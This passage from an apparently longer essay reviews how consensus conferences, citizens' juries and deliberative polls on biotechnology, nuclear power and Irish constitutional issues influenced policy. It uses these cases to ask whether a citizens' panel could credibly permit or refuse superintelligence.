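Sclove's list of Danish conferences from 1987 to 2005 has 24 entries, on subjects including private cars, telecommuting, fishing and electronic surveillance. His three examples of direct influence on Parliament all come from conferences in the late 1980s. They are only examples, and he says the conferences were not meant to determine policy, though some did affect it. But a reader who knows only about the conferences on transgenic animals and irradiation could overestimate how often Parliament acted on a panel's advice.

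### Influence or coincidence

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, the political scientist Simon Joss (1998) made the main attempt to measure the conferences' impact on Parliament and public debate. According to Sclove, the politicians Joss interviewed generally valued the process, and several eagerly took conference reports down from their office shelves.

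Opinion surveys in 1995 indicated that about 35% of Danes knew about consensus conferences. Each conference involved only about 15 citizens, so the Board reached well beyond its panels. But people can know that a conference took place without having followed its arguments or changed their minds.

The interviews have a similar limit. A politician may keep a report because it persuaded her or because it supports what she already thought. Quoting a report in Parliament would also prove little, since a speaker who has already decided how to vote will quote whatever helps. Better evidence would be a member who switched sides after reading a report, or a panel that opposed what most of Parliament was about to do and got it to change course.

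It is hard to tell whether consensus conferences influenced the gene technology decisions, because Danish politicians were willing to restrict the field anyway. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* describes an act of Parliament prohibiting the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a special case. The magazine called the act unique because other countries had no such law. A parliament prepared to pass it might well have refused to fund work on transgenic animals even if citizens had given no advice. Parliament also had other advisers, including the Danish Council of Ethics, an expert body founded in 1987 to advise on new medical technologies.

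Public opinion could also have influenced both the panel and the politicians in the same direction. If most Danes distrusted irradiated food, a panel of 15 would probably say so in its report, and politicians would have an electoral reason to ban it. The report might still have mattered by showing that the distrust persisted after a long discussion with experts, or by settling which exceptions were acceptable. The surviving evidence makes it plausible that the conferences influenced some decisions, but doesn't establish that any would have gone the other way without them.

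Sclove also cites a 1991 European Commission study that found that more Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy than citizens elsewhere in Europe. He suggests that people more readily accept decisions that respond to a wide range of citizens. Danes may instead have supported the policy because it was cautious, or understood it because of the hundreds of local debates. Under either explanation, the panels themselves need not have given the policy any authority.

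Horst and Irwin argue against judging public deliberation solely by its effect on legislation, because it also shapes institutions and a nation's idea of itself. That is a fair defence of the Danish conferences as public education, but it would be little help to a panel that refused to authorize superintelligence and was ignored by the government.

### Why politicians paid attention

The Board had an unusually direct route to Parliament, which had created it and whose research committee served as its point of contact. Members of Parliament could request a conference, and the Board scheduled conferences some months before an expected decision, so a report could reach politicians when they needed advice but hadn't yet committed to a position. This timing also makes a conference's influence harder to prove, because Parliament would have acted soon afterwards anyway.

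Press coverage gave politicians another reason to read the reports. The Board also had money to spread the results. According to *The Danish Board of Technology*, an undated account by the Co-Intelligence Institute, the Board received an annual public subsidy of about 13 million kroner, then worth $1.7 million, and spent a third of its budget on public education. During the late 1980s and early 1990s, it subsidized more than 600 local debates on biotechnology, which informed people beyond the 15 citizens at a conference and those who read about it in the newspapers.

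These debates suited a country with a long tradition of adult education. The 19th-century pastor N. F. S. Grundtvig inspired Denmark's folk high schools, where adults study and discuss without sitting exams. Horst and Irwin connect the Danish model to the *folkelig*, the idea that the common good belongs to the people as a whole. In such a culture, a politician who dismissed a panel of ordinary citizens as ignorant would have risked looking arrogant. Lars Klüver, of the Board, claimed in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998) that lay people had "large political credibility" that no single academic could obtain. He had an interest in saying so, but Joss's interviews with politicians suggest he was at least partly right.

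Horst and Irwin warn that the search for consensus can also hide conflict. Governments often support public dialogue because they hope it will prevent controversy, and an agreed report can make remaining opponents look unreasonable. A committee of the British House of Lords examined the Danish institutions in 2000 and praised them for giving a suspicious public "reassurance and, to some extent, involvement". A government that wanted to build superintelligence might care more about reassuring the public than involving it.

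### The loss of public funding

In late 2011 Danish politicians planned to close the Board as part of the 2012 national budget. Directors of its sister organizations in Germany, Britain, Norway, the Netherlands and elsewhere protested in an open letter to the president and all members of Parliament. They called the Board a leader in public participation and asked Parliament to reconsider (EPTA 2011).

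Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012) repealed the founding statute of the Danish Board of Technology, with effect from 20 June 2012. The research ministry took over the Board's assets and debts, and the minister dismissed its governors. On the same day, a non-profit foundation took over the Board's name and activities.

The foundation had to earn its income from projects for clients such as municipalities, government agencies and the European Commission. EPTA put the foundation's expected turnover for 2012 at about 9 million kroner. The foundation could still work for Parliament, but their relationship was undefined at first. The founders expected the parliamentary research committee to name two members of the foundation's board of representatives and planned an evaluation in 2013 to clarify the rest.

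Joss found some goodwill among politicians in the 1990s, but Parliament still abolished the Danish Board of Technology in 2012. An ordinary statute was enough, even though the Board's panels had only advised Parliament. A legislature could likewise abolish a citizens' assembly that refused to permit superintelligence, unless a constitution or treaty protected the assembly.

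## What did consensus conferences on biotechnology and nanotechnology change outside Denmark?

Many of the countries that borrowed the Danish format in the 1990s copied the lay panel and the public hearings but not the close connection to parliament. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, counted at least 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999, in countries as far apart as Norway, South Korea and New Zealand. Twelve of them were about genetic technologies, mostly genetically modified (GM) crops and food.

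Denmark's first conference, in 1987, took place while companies were still developing GM crops. Farmers began to grow the crops on a large scale in 1996, and most of the foreign conferences on GM food took place between then and 1999, after companies had made the main technical and commercial decisions. Marris and Joly suspect that governments wanted a way out of a public controversy more than early advice on which technologies to develop.

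Levidow (2022) thinks that such exercises helped somewhat to hold governments accountable for the criteria they used to regulate GM crops, but not for their choices about innovation. Whether to build superintelligence is a choice about innovation, so if Levidow is right, these conferences offer few precedents for letting a citizens' panel make it.

### Two British consultations

The Science Museum in London and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, held Britain's first consensus conference in November 1994. The Independent reported that the organizers advertised for volunteers and drew 16 people at random from the 400 who replied. The panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to *Consensus Conferences*. Times Higher Education reported that the members settled on seven questions about plant biotechnology over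 two weekends, then debated them with experts for three days in front of the press and public.

One question they planned to ask was "Why do we need this new technology?", which a specialist in crop safety has no special authority to answer. Levidow and other critics complained that the format separated experts from lay people so sharply that it tended to discredit non-scientific objections. Marris and Joly quote Levidow's remark that the organizers were trying to "technologize democracy" rather than democratize technology.

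The government had not called the conference, and Parliament's technology office took no official part, although its director sat on the steering committee. The conference produced 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, which Guston (1998), in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*, compares with the thin coverage of a later American conference. This coverage may have put some pressure on ministers, but it did not oblige them to reply.

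In June 2003 an arm's-length body ran a national debate on GM food, called "GM Nation?", for the British government. It consisted mostly of about 675 open meetings. Anyone could attend, so committed opponents of GM food may have come in large numbers. As a check, the organizers also convened ten small groups that each met for two full days, two weeks apart.

*Deliberative Impacts* (Goodin and Dryzek 2006), a survey of how mini-publics affect politics, summarizes the official report on the debate. People were uneasy about GM food, few wanted GM crops grown commercially any time soon, and attitudes hardened as people became more involved in the subject. The government replied that existing regulation could deal with most of these concerns and that it would continue to assess each crop separately. It promised further steps on labelling, choice for farmers and shoppers, and how GM and other crops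 could coexist.

Goodin and Dryzek admit that much of this reply restated existing policy. They still credit the debate with slowing the introduction of GM crops, because ministers had hoped to move policy in the industry's favour but failed. They may be right, but ministers had other warnings too. Marris and Joly report that by 1997 food manufacturers and distributors in Europe were promising customers they would not use GM products, even authorized ones.

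### A French debate after the decision

In 1994 the company Ciba-Geigy asked for permission to sell Bt176, a maize engineered to resist insects and a herbicide. It applied through France, then the European country friendliest to GM crops. When Europe's environment ministers voted in June 1996, only France supported the application, and 13 countries opposed it. The European Commission approved the maize anyway. The French government then allowed companies to import and sell it but prohibited farmers from growing it. Environmentalists, farmers and the industry all called this policy incoherent.

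A new left–green government tried to end the confusion in November 1997. It authorized farmers to grow the maize and, in the same press release, announced a public debate on the Danish model. It would approve no GM plants other than maize until the debate was over and scientific studies had shown that they posed no risk to the environment. Eight pressure groups, including Greenpeace, accused the government of consulting the public only to make people accept a decision it had already made.

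The government handed the conference to OPECST, the French parliament's office for technology assessment, which agreed on condition that ministers had no influence over the process. This protected the panel from interference but also meant that no minister was responsible for the result. OPECST's members, all elected politicians, insisted that 15 citizens could not represent the French population and that only elected representatives could legitimately advise the government.

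The organizers also feared that pressure groups would manipulate the panel, so they left interest groups off the steering committee, which consisted of seven academics. They had a marketing agency recruit the citizens because newspaper advertisements might attract activists in disguise. Several environmental groups distrusted the arrangement and refused to take part. Critics often suggested a referendum as a more democratic alternative.

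One citizen dropped out, and the remaining 14 questioned the experts in public in June 1998. They interrupted speakers and made them return to skipped points, so the newspaper *Libération* called them discourteous. The citizens rejected a moratorium on GM crops but asked for close regulation and a greater role for non-experts in overseeing the technology, according to BioCentury's *French referees issue split decision* (1998). BioWorld reported that they also wanted the law to make anyone who released or sold GM organisms liable for harm to people, and to give victims up to ten years to complain. Some members saw benefits for agriculture but thought the first GM plants had mostly served producers' economic interests.

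BioCentury expected this advice to do much to shape the government's attitude, but the government never explicitly responded to it. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the member of parliament who organized the conference, was also conducting his own inquiry, which heard more than 200 people. In OPECST's *Making use of genes* (1998), he took his own position after considering all their views, with the citizens' report as one contribution among many. Participedia, a database of exercises in public participation, concludes that the citizens' report apparently had little impact on policy.

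French policy did become much stricter. In June 1999 the government called for a halt to new GM authorizations throughout the European Union, and in effect obtained one. The panel's members had considered a moratorium a year earlier and rejected it, so the timing is not enough to credit the panel with the change.

### Monsanto's surprise in Australia

*Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the conferences on food biotechnology that Australia, Canada and Denmark each held in March 1999. Australians had hardly debated the subject before then. Goodin and Dryzek write that the Australian conference received substantial media coverage and that legislators cited it in later debates. The Australian panel recommended caution but, like the French one, didn't ask for a ban or a moratorium.

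The conference had a clearer effect on the industry than on the law. Monsanto, the main company selling GM technology, sent a representative who treated the citizens as if they needed instruction and reassurance. They reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor of the chamber and sat in the balcony when the report was delivered. Goodin and Dryzek say that Monsanto then realized it could lose the argument in public and changed its communications strategy. The government's research organization, which favoured GM crops, also realized that it needed to talk with the public instead of just informing it.

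A company can change how it talks to the public without changing what it sells. Still, Monsanto had a commercial reason to take the complaints of about 15 citizens seriously, because people could refuse to buy GM food. A developer of superintelligence that sold mainly to governments and large firms would have less to fear from such complaints.

### Guston's search for effects

The most careful study of a single conference's effects is about one on telecommunications. A group of universities, non-profits and other bodies, including the National Science Foundation, held it in April 1997 at Tufts University, near Boston. It was the first American consensus conference and cost about $64,000. The organizers found nine of the panel's 15 members by calling about half of a list of 2,000 random telephone numbers. They recruited the other six through posters and community groups to make the panel more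 diverse.

Seven to nine months after the conference, David Guston's students interviewed 37 people connected with it, including 14 of the panel's members. Guston looked for four kinds of impact, not only changes to laws and regulations, because a conference might also change how officials, experts or citizens think.

| Kind of impact | What would count | What Guston found |
|---|---|---|
| Actual impact | A change in a law, budget, regulation or other official decision | None |
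| Impact on general thinking | New agendas, vocabulary or ways of framing the issue among policymakers who took no part | Almost none on telecommunications; some interest in citizens' panels as a method |
| Training of knowledgeable personnel | Learning by the experts, organizers and steering committee | 3 of 20 learned about telecommunications; 11 of 20 learned about citizen participation |
| Interaction with lay knowledge | Learning by the panel and the wider public | 9 of 14 members learned about telecommunications; little reached anyone else |

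The panel had no effect on policy, for several reasons. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law in 1996, and the panel's four-page statement was too broad to help officials with the detailed rules that remained. The members knew which issues were pending and chose not to address them. The organizers had formal ties to only two people in the federal government. They tried and failed to involve Vice President Al Gore, and a record snowstorm kept a *New York Times* reporter away.

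The citizens enjoyed the experience, and all 14 said they would very likely serve again. Twelve thought that such panels could rebuild trust between citizens and government, though some added that the government would have to act on the advice. Only four felt better able to influence policy. Guston accepts that the organizers mainly wanted to test whether the format would work in the United States. But he argues that once they had shown it did, holding more panels without seeking an impact would be "a cruel hoax on the participants".

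The citizens on the Boston panel also never questioned all the experts together, because the organizers couldn't afford to keep the experts there for the whole conference. Sclove, who helped to organize the event, regretted this in *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, though he thought it went reasonably well otherwise. A panel on superintelligence would badly need to question its experts together, so that citizens could use each expert's claims to challenge the others. Otherwise, the panel might hear one scientist call the danger of extinction negligible and another call it serious, and never hear either answer the other.

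### Nanotechnology and another demonstration

In 2003, six years after the Boston panel, Congress passed an act on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The act requires the responsible agency to ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns receive attention as the technology develops. Goodin and Dryzek point out that it names consensus conferences as one way to do this. The act made the conferences a source of public input into research policy, but researchers did not need a panel's approval to proceed.

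The National Citizens' Technology Forum later brought citizens together to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement. Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), in *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, call it the first nationwide consensus conference in the United States. They argue that it showed such a conference could work there, because the organizers ran it across three time zones and the process suited American political norms.

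Twelve years earlier, the organizers in Boston had also seen their conference as a proof of concept. Anyone planning a national assembly on superintelligence would want to know that citizens scattered across a continent can take part in the same deliberation. But this doesn't show whether an agency would cancel a research programme because citizens objected to it, and Guston's complaint about panels that only demonstrate the method is harder to answer after a second proof of concept.

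### Why the same format had different effects

Dryzek and Tucker show in *Deliberative innovation to different effect* that consensus conferences on GM food in Denmark, France and the United States had very different potential because the countries' political systems differed. Danes expected their politicians to respond to a panel. In France, ministers started the process and then kept their distance from it. The organizers of the Boston panel were mostly private groups that had to look for politicians who would listen.

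So a government can't reproduce Denmark's results just by copying the number of panellists and the timetable. A law that made a panel's verdict binding would depend less on political custom, but politicians would have to pass it, and they may not want to in a country where they habitually ignore such panels.

They may be especially reluctant if they can guess what the panel will recommend. Dryzek, Goodin and colleagues (2009), in *Promethean Elites Encounter Precautionary Publics*, studied lay panels on GM food in France, the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Switzerland. The panels' recommendations almost always reflected a more precautionary outlook than the one common among governing elites, whom Dryzek and colleagues call Promethean for their confidence in technology.

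Dryzek and colleagues think the gap has structural causes. In France, one was probably outside pressure on the government. The European Commission was pushing it to approve GM products, and it feared that the United States would complain to the World Trade Organization if it didn't. The 14 citizens had no trade negotiations to worry about and could give more weight to long-term harm.

Governments can benefit from convening panels even if panels usually want more caution than governments do. The French government, for example, gained a respectable reason to delay difficult decisions. Elsewhere, a sponsor may plan to ignore the panel's answer. Goodin and Dryzek recount an allegation that the premier of New South Wales promised the beverage industry he would introduce no law on container deposits, no matter what a citizens' jury funded by his government recommended.

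A panel can't do much to legitimate a policy that its advice hardly affects. Dryzek and colleagues think panels could legitimate policy where elites are less Promethean, and they give the example of Denmark, where many politicians believed that environmental protection and economic growth could go together. Elsewhere a panel could even weaken a government's position. Goodin and Dryzek suggest that opponents of a policy may treat a mini-public as the system's last chance, and feel justified in more militant protest if the government ignores a verdict in their favour. A government that went ahead with superintelligence after a citizens' panel rejected it would face the same danger.

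### Whether citizens would refuse superintelligence

A panel can be more cautious than an enthusiastic government and still say yes, as the French and Australian panels on GM crops in effect did. The study of GM panels therefore doesn't show that citizens would refuse to permit superintelligence, though opponents might read it that way. Marris and Joly note that both industry and campaigners in France had expected a plain verdict for or against GM crops. They should have known from earlier conferences that panels usually set conditions under which a technology may proceed.

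It is also unclear which elites would be less cautious than a panel on superintelligence. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would resemble the governments that favoured GM crops. But Anthropic's Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, which is about as cautious as a panel could be.

The results from the six countries are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be, because all the panels considered the same technology and governments tended to convene them once it had become controversial. Members may already have had doubts when they arrived. "GM Nation?" provides some evidence that engagement itself made people warier, but most participants had chosen to attend, and people who are easily alarmed may be more willing to do so.

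GM food also offered ordinary people little in return for the risk. The French prime minister's office observed in 1997 that citizens would accept genetic modification for making medicines but were reluctant to accept it in food. A Danish panel had made much the same distinction in 1992. If developers could persuade citizens that superintelligence would cure diseases, a panel might be more willing to permit it than the record on food suggests. But the possible harm is also far greater. A panel on superintelligence might have to weigh a 10% chance that it would kill everyone, a risk that people who objected to Bt176 did not have to consider.

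The timing would also be different for superintelligence. Most of the foreign panels on GM food met when the crops were already on the market, and the French one met after the government had let farmers grow GM maize. Asking for labels and liability is easier than demanding that a government reverse itself. If citizens considered superintelligence before anyone had built it, they would be freer to refuse it.

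The record does support the more modest forecast that a panel would probably demand stricter terms than a government eager to proceed would choose by itself. But some of the terms panels have requested would be of little use for superintelligence. The French citizens wanted victims to have ten years to bring a claim and suppliers to be able to trace GM seed. A court can compensate a farmer whose field is contaminated, but not the victims of a disaster that leaves no claimants and no court. Citizens who looked for conditions that would make superintelligence acceptable might find that nobody could yet meet them, so a panel inclined to say "yes, if" could end up postponing permission.

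## Has a citizens' panel ever allowed or stopped a hazardous technology?

South Korea came closest to letting ordinary citizens authorize a dangerous technology. In 2017, its government paused work on two partly built nuclear reactors while 471 people considered whether to finish them, and resumed it after they voted yes. In 2016, a jury of about 350 South Australians rejected a plan to import nuclear waste, and the state's premier eventually dropped it. In Japan, a deliberative poll in 2012 helped move the government towards ending nuclear power, but the next government abandoned that goal. None of the three panels had the legal power to decide, so each depended on politicians to act on its answer.

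### South Korea's two reactors

President Moon Jae-in had promised during his election campaign to halt construction of the Shin-Gori 5 and 6 reactors, near the port of Busan. The nuclear regulator had already approved them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they were 29.5% complete and that the project had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion) so far.

Moon's government appointed a committee to run a public debate instead of cancelling the reactors at once, and Moon promised to respect its recommendation, according to Aju Business Daily. The company building the reactors suspended work for three months, at an expected cost of $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. The pause protected the panel's freedom to reject the reactors, a protection the French panel on GM crops did not have.

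The committee first interviewed about 20,000 people by phone. Participedia reports that 5,981 were willing to take part, and the committee randomly chose 500 of them, taking account of the country's demographics. On 16 September, 478 people came to an orientation day, and 471 stayed until the final vote a month later. Almost 30% of those interviewed had volunteered, whereas at most one in ten people replied to the Danish Board of Technology's invitations. The Korean panel was therefore less likely to consist of people with an unusual interest in the subject.

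On 28 September the committee mailed participants a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the chapters on the procedure and on nuclear science and history, and each side wrote a chapter arguing its own case. Participants also heard lectures from rival experts, questioned them, and discussed the issue in small groups, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). This made it hard for either side to complain that the organizers had hidden its case, but participants still had to decide for themselves whom to believe when the two sides' chapters disagreed.

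The committee surveyed opinion four times, starting with the phone interviews. In the last survey, at the end of a three-day session in October, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. Jung (2017), in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project*, noted that the gap was larger than many had expected and well outside the survey's 3.5-point margin of error. Kim Ji-hyung, who led the committee, said that members had grown increasingly convinced that construction should resume, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their minds.

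The panel also voted on how much the country should rely on nuclear power. Power Magazine reported that 53.2% wanted to reduce its role, 35.5% wanted to keep it as it was and 9.7% wanted to increase it. At least 12.7% of the participants therefore wanted both to finish the reactors and to use less nuclear power. If those people had voted to abandon the reactors, construction would have lost. Most of the panel agreed with the direction of Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power, although Aju Business Daily called the outcome a blow to it. A panel that let one company finish one very advanced AI system might likewise oppose building any more.

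Supporters of nuclear power have some grounds to discount the vote on its future role. The deliberation had mostly concerned the two reactors, and participants may have given too much weight to the closing presentation by the side that wanted to cancel the reactors, which they heard shortly before the final survey. But most participants still didn't support cancelling the reactors, so they weren't simply agreeing with the last speaker.

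Moon accepted the result. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quoted him thanking the committee for "making the difficult choices on behalf of the people" and asking supporters of his election pledge to respect the recommendation. A Korean in Ruth's position, who thought the reactors endangered her, could have objected that she had never asked anyone to make that choice for her.

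The Korean case is better evidence of a panel's influence than anything from Denmark, because the president had campaigned on cancelling the reactors and the panel voted to finish them. He may have welcomed a way out of his pledge, since cancelling them would have wasted the money already spent and hurt the local economy. But he had promised in advance to respect the outcome, so if the panel had voted to abandon the reactors, he could not have finished them without breaking his word.

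### A refusal in South Australia

South Australia's government had set up a royal commission, an official inquiry, into whether the state should play a larger part in the nuclear industry. The commission recommended that the state consider storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste. It estimated that the business could earn $100 billion more than it cost, according to InDaily's *There's no foreseeable opportunity for this*. The Ecologist's *No way! South Australians reject international nuclear waste dump*, a hostile account, put the proposed amounts at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of less dangerous material.

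The premier, Jay Weatherill, then consulted the public. A first jury of 50 people picked out the parts of the commission's report that everyone needed to discuss, and the government held more than 200 public sessions across the state. A second jury of about 350 people considered under what circumstances, if any, South Australia could take the waste. Its members met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016. They heard from specialists in economics, safety and the environment, and from Aboriginal representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of the jurors concluded that the state should not take the waste under any circumstances.

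This answer was unusually firm. Lay panels on GM crops had mostly set conditions under which the technology could proceed. In its wording, the government invited the South Australian jurors to do the same, but most of them decided that no conditions would be good enough.

The jurors' main reasons were distrust of government and doubts about the economics. The forecast profits depended on foreign customers paying the state to take their waste, and jurors who didn't believe the forecast had little reason to accept any danger. Distrust of government is harder for a project's supporters to overcome, because a safer container or a more remote site wouldn't satisfy someone who doubted the people in charge. A panel on superintelligence could similarly distrust a developer whose safety plan looked sound.

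Aboriginal witnesses also influenced the outcome. In the Parliament of South Australia's *House of Assembly* (2016), the official record of debates, Weatherill recalled that they had asked the jury to stand up for them and help protect their land. He credited the jury with uncovering "a profound issue" in the state's relationship with Aboriginal people. He had already said that Aboriginal communities could veto any proposal, and the opposition leader, Steven Marshall, asked whether he would therefore ignore a referendum that approved the dump.

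Before the jury had finished, World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* complained that the supposedly random selection of jurors gave extra weight to people who had opted in. This is a fair worry because opponents of a nuclear dump may be keener than others to spend three weekends discussing it. Only a large bias could turn a minority into two-thirds of a jury, but organizers who hope the losing side will accept a verdict should avoid a selection method that is so easy to criticize.

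Marshall withdrew his Liberal Party's support for the plan within days of the verdict. A business lobbyist who had wanted the state to keep investigating it told InDaily, in *DUMPED* (2016), that "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." Weatherill was reluctant to accept the verdict and suggested a statewide referendum, saying it was "a matter that the people should decide, not political parties" (SBS, 2016). The next day he told the Parliament of South Australia that there would be no referendum unless the opposition supported the plan, which it would not do.

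Weatherill declared the plan dead in June 2017. The New Daily's *Weatherill rejects SA nuclear-waste dump plan once and for all* (2017) reported that his government would not hold the referendum even if it won the next election. He blamed the lack of bipartisan support. Marshall faced an election and might have turned against an unpopular project anyway, but he did so just after the jury's answer, which made it much safer for him. The jury probably helped to stop the dump by making it more politically damaging to support.

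### Japan's plan to abandon nuclear power

After the March 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan's government reviewed its energy policy from scratch. In the summer of 2012 it asked the public whether nuclear power should supply 0%, 15% or 20–25% of the country's electricity in 2030. It held hearings in eleven places, invited written comments and commissioned a deliberative poll. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) quotes Fishkin's claim that no government had ever commissioned such a poll before making an important national decision.

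The organizers telephoned 6,849 voters, of whom 285 came to Tokyo for a weekend of discussion in August. They rated each option from 0 to 10. *エネルギー・環境の選択肢に関する討論型世論調査*, Fishkin's official report on the poll, found that support for zero nuclear power rose from 60% in the phone survey to 67.4% after the discussions. Support for the 15% option fell from 47.8% to 40.4%, and for the 20–25% option from 29.8% to 23.9%. The figures add up to more than 100% because participants could support more than one option.

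Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions* reported a stricter count, which included only each participant's highest-rated option. By that measure, support for the zero option rose from 32.6% to 46.7%, compared with two-thirds on the other count. If a law let a poll lift a ban on superintelligence, the choice between two such counts could decide the outcome, so the law would have to specify one before anyone knew the results.

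The poll is also weaker evidence of the effect of deliberation than its headline result suggests. On the stricter count, support for zero had already reached 41.1% when participants arrived in Tokyo, so more than half of the increase came before they deliberated together. Most had read at least half of the briefing material by then, and many may have talked about it at home. On the looser count, an increase as large as Fishkin's would occur by chance about 8% of the time if opinion had not changed.

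The share of participants who called safety the most important consideration in choosing sources of energy rose from 68.4% to 80.7%. When they arrived, only 6.4% trusted information from the government and 3.6% trusted the electricity companies, though these were the bodies that would have to provide that safety. Fishkin attributes this distrust to the trauma of the accident.

In *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, Matsui (2020) judges that Japan's participants were far less representative than Korea's. Only about 4% of the people surveyed by phone came to the weekend. Fishkin acknowledges that the group had too many men and too few housewives, but he found no significant difference between participants and non-participants in their initial views of the three options. Matsui also argues that Japan's government was much less committed to its poll than Korea's was.

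The poll was one of several influences on the government. Organizers estimated that 200,000 people protested outside the prime minister's office on 29 June, and nearly 90% of the 89,124 written comments called for an end to nuclear power. *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* (White 2015) includes an interview with a former official in that office, who believed that without the combined influence of the national debate and the demonstrations, the government would have chosen the 15% option. The evidence cannot separate the effect of the poll of 285 people in Tokyo from that of the protests.

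In September 2012 the Energy and Environment Council's *Innovative Strategy for Energy and the Environment* committed the government to policies that would allow Japan to run no reactors in the 2030s. The cabinet did not fully endorse the strategy, saying it would take it into account while talking to local governments and other countries and keeping its policies flexible. The United States had objected that a Japanese withdrawal would harm American reactor makers, and Britain and France worried about waste that Japan had agreed to take back. Allies could put similar pressure on a government whose citizens had voted to refuse superintelligence.

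The governing party lost an election in December, three months after announcing the strategy. Exit polls found that most voters still wanted to phase out nuclear power, but the issue had not decided how they voted. The new government restarted the review, removed most of the nuclear critics from the advisory process and gave its advisers no documents about the previous summer's debate. White adds that the debate had been rushed, which made it easier for supporters of nuclear power to attack the result. The previous government had published the programme only three days before the debate began.

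In its 2014 energy plan, Japan's government called nuclear power an important source of electricity but still promised to reduce the country's dependence on it. The cabinet dropped that promise in February 2025. *Japan's Energy Plan* reports that the government now wants to raise nuclear power's share of electricity from 8.5% in 2023 to around 20% by 2040, which is close to the option that had the least support in 2012.

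### Why some verdicts lasted

| | South Korea, 2017 | South Australia, 2016 | Japan, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At stake | Two partly built reactors | Storage of foreign nuclear waste | Nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 |
| Government's promise | To respect the recommendation | To hear the jury's advice | To weigh the poll with hearings, comments and opinion surveys |
| Ease of reversal | Harder as building went on | Easy, since nobody had built anything | Easy until reactors closed for good |
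| Outcome | Construction resumed | Premier dropped the plan after seven months | New government dropped the goal within months |

Korea and Japan differed partly because of how much each government had promised. Moon had promised to follow one panel's answer to one question, so everyone could see whether he kept his word. Japan's government had promised only to listen to several sources of opinion, and the government that replaced it had made no promise.

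But South Australia's premier had made no firm promise either, and the refusal there survived. How much politicians had to do afterwards seems to have mattered more. Korea's government had to let builders return to a site, and every month of construction made it more expensive for a later government to reverse the decision. South Australia's government had to do nothing. To carry out Japan's phase-out, a series of governments would have had to resist the nuclear industry for more than 20 years, and the first one lost office after three months.

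A panel's permission to build superintelligence would probably last, as Korea's did, because developers would use it at once and nobody could undo the result. A refusal would resemble South Australia's only if nobody was close to building superintelligence. If companies already had the computers and researchers and wanted to continue, each new government would have to keep the ban in force against their lobbying, which is closer to what Japan faced. A refusal might therefore need more legal protection than a permission to last as long.

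### How superintelligence differs from nuclear power

The Korean panel was considering nuclear reactors, which engineers had used for decades, so its members could learn how often reactors had failed and what had happened to the people nearby. Japan held its poll after a serious accident, so participants knew what one looked like. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a panel would have to rely on theory and on the behaviour of weaker systems, and it couldn't safely wait to learn more from an accident.

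Korea's regulator had also approved the reactors as safe before the panel met, so the citizens only had to decide whether the country wanted them. No regulator has comparable experience in certifying superintelligence as safe. A panel asked to judge its safety as well as its desirability would face a technical question on which experts disagree, and a vote of 59.5% in favour would be weak evidence that the engineering was sound.

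The possible harm from a reactor or a waste dump is also mostly local, though nuclear waste stays dangerous for a very long time. More than 70% of the Japanese participants agreed that the waste's effects on future generations were a reason to stop using nuclear power as soon as possible. Still, a meltdown at Shin-Gori would have left most of the world's population unharmed and able to shut other reactors down.

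People can disagree about who should have a say even when the potential harm is local. The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee "81.4% Support in Resident Vote"* describes a later Korean dispute over storage for used fuel at the Wolseong plant in Gyeongju. In 2020, 81.4% of a residents' panel supported the storage, but anti-nuclear groups called the process invalid because it had excluded citizens of nearby Ulsan. The organizers could have answered that complaint by including people from a wider area, but for superintelligence that area would have to be the whole world.

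South Australia's premier offered Aboriginal communities a veto because the dump would have been on their land. This is a reasonable way to protect a small group from a majority that would bear less of the risk. But if superintelligence threatens everyone, giving each community at risk a veto would let any one of them stop it for the whole world, including people such as Daniel who hope it will save their lives.

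## Do voters accept what citizens' assemblies recommend?

South Australia's premier suggested a referendum after his citizens' jury rejected the nuclear dump, but never held one. In Ireland the constitution can change only if voters approve, so an assembly's proposal to amend it goes to a referendum if politicians take it up. Voters agreed with such bodies on same-sex marriage in 2015 and on abortion in 2018. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments about families and care that had begun in an assembly, but the government had rewritten both.

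### From an assembly to a referendum

In Ireland, the two houses of the Oireachtas, the national parliament, pass a resolution that sets up a mini-public and gives it topics. Its members hear evidence, vote, and send a report to parliament. For abortion and the 2024 amendments, a committee of politicians then studied the report and made its own recommendations. The government then drafts a bill to amend the constitution, both houses pass it, and the voters decide.

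An Irish assembly therefore has no power to authorize anything. Mary Laffoy, who chaired the one on abortion, told the parliamentary committee that its conclusions were only recommendations and that it "does not, cannot and should not usurp the role" of elected politicians (Oireachtas, 2017). An Irish citizen in Ruth's position could have campaigned against the assembly's advice and then voted against it, which partly answers the objection that she is being asked to defer to strangers.

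Politicians also choose which recommendations reach the voters. According to the Citizens' Assembly website, the first of these bodies, the Constitutional Convention, produced nine reports, including ones on the voting age and electoral reform. *Summary of Referendums*, a table of every Irish referendum result since 1937, lists no later vote on either subject. Governments probably favour proposals they expect voters to approve, so the Irish results can't show how voters would treat everything an assembly recommends.

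### Same-sex marriage

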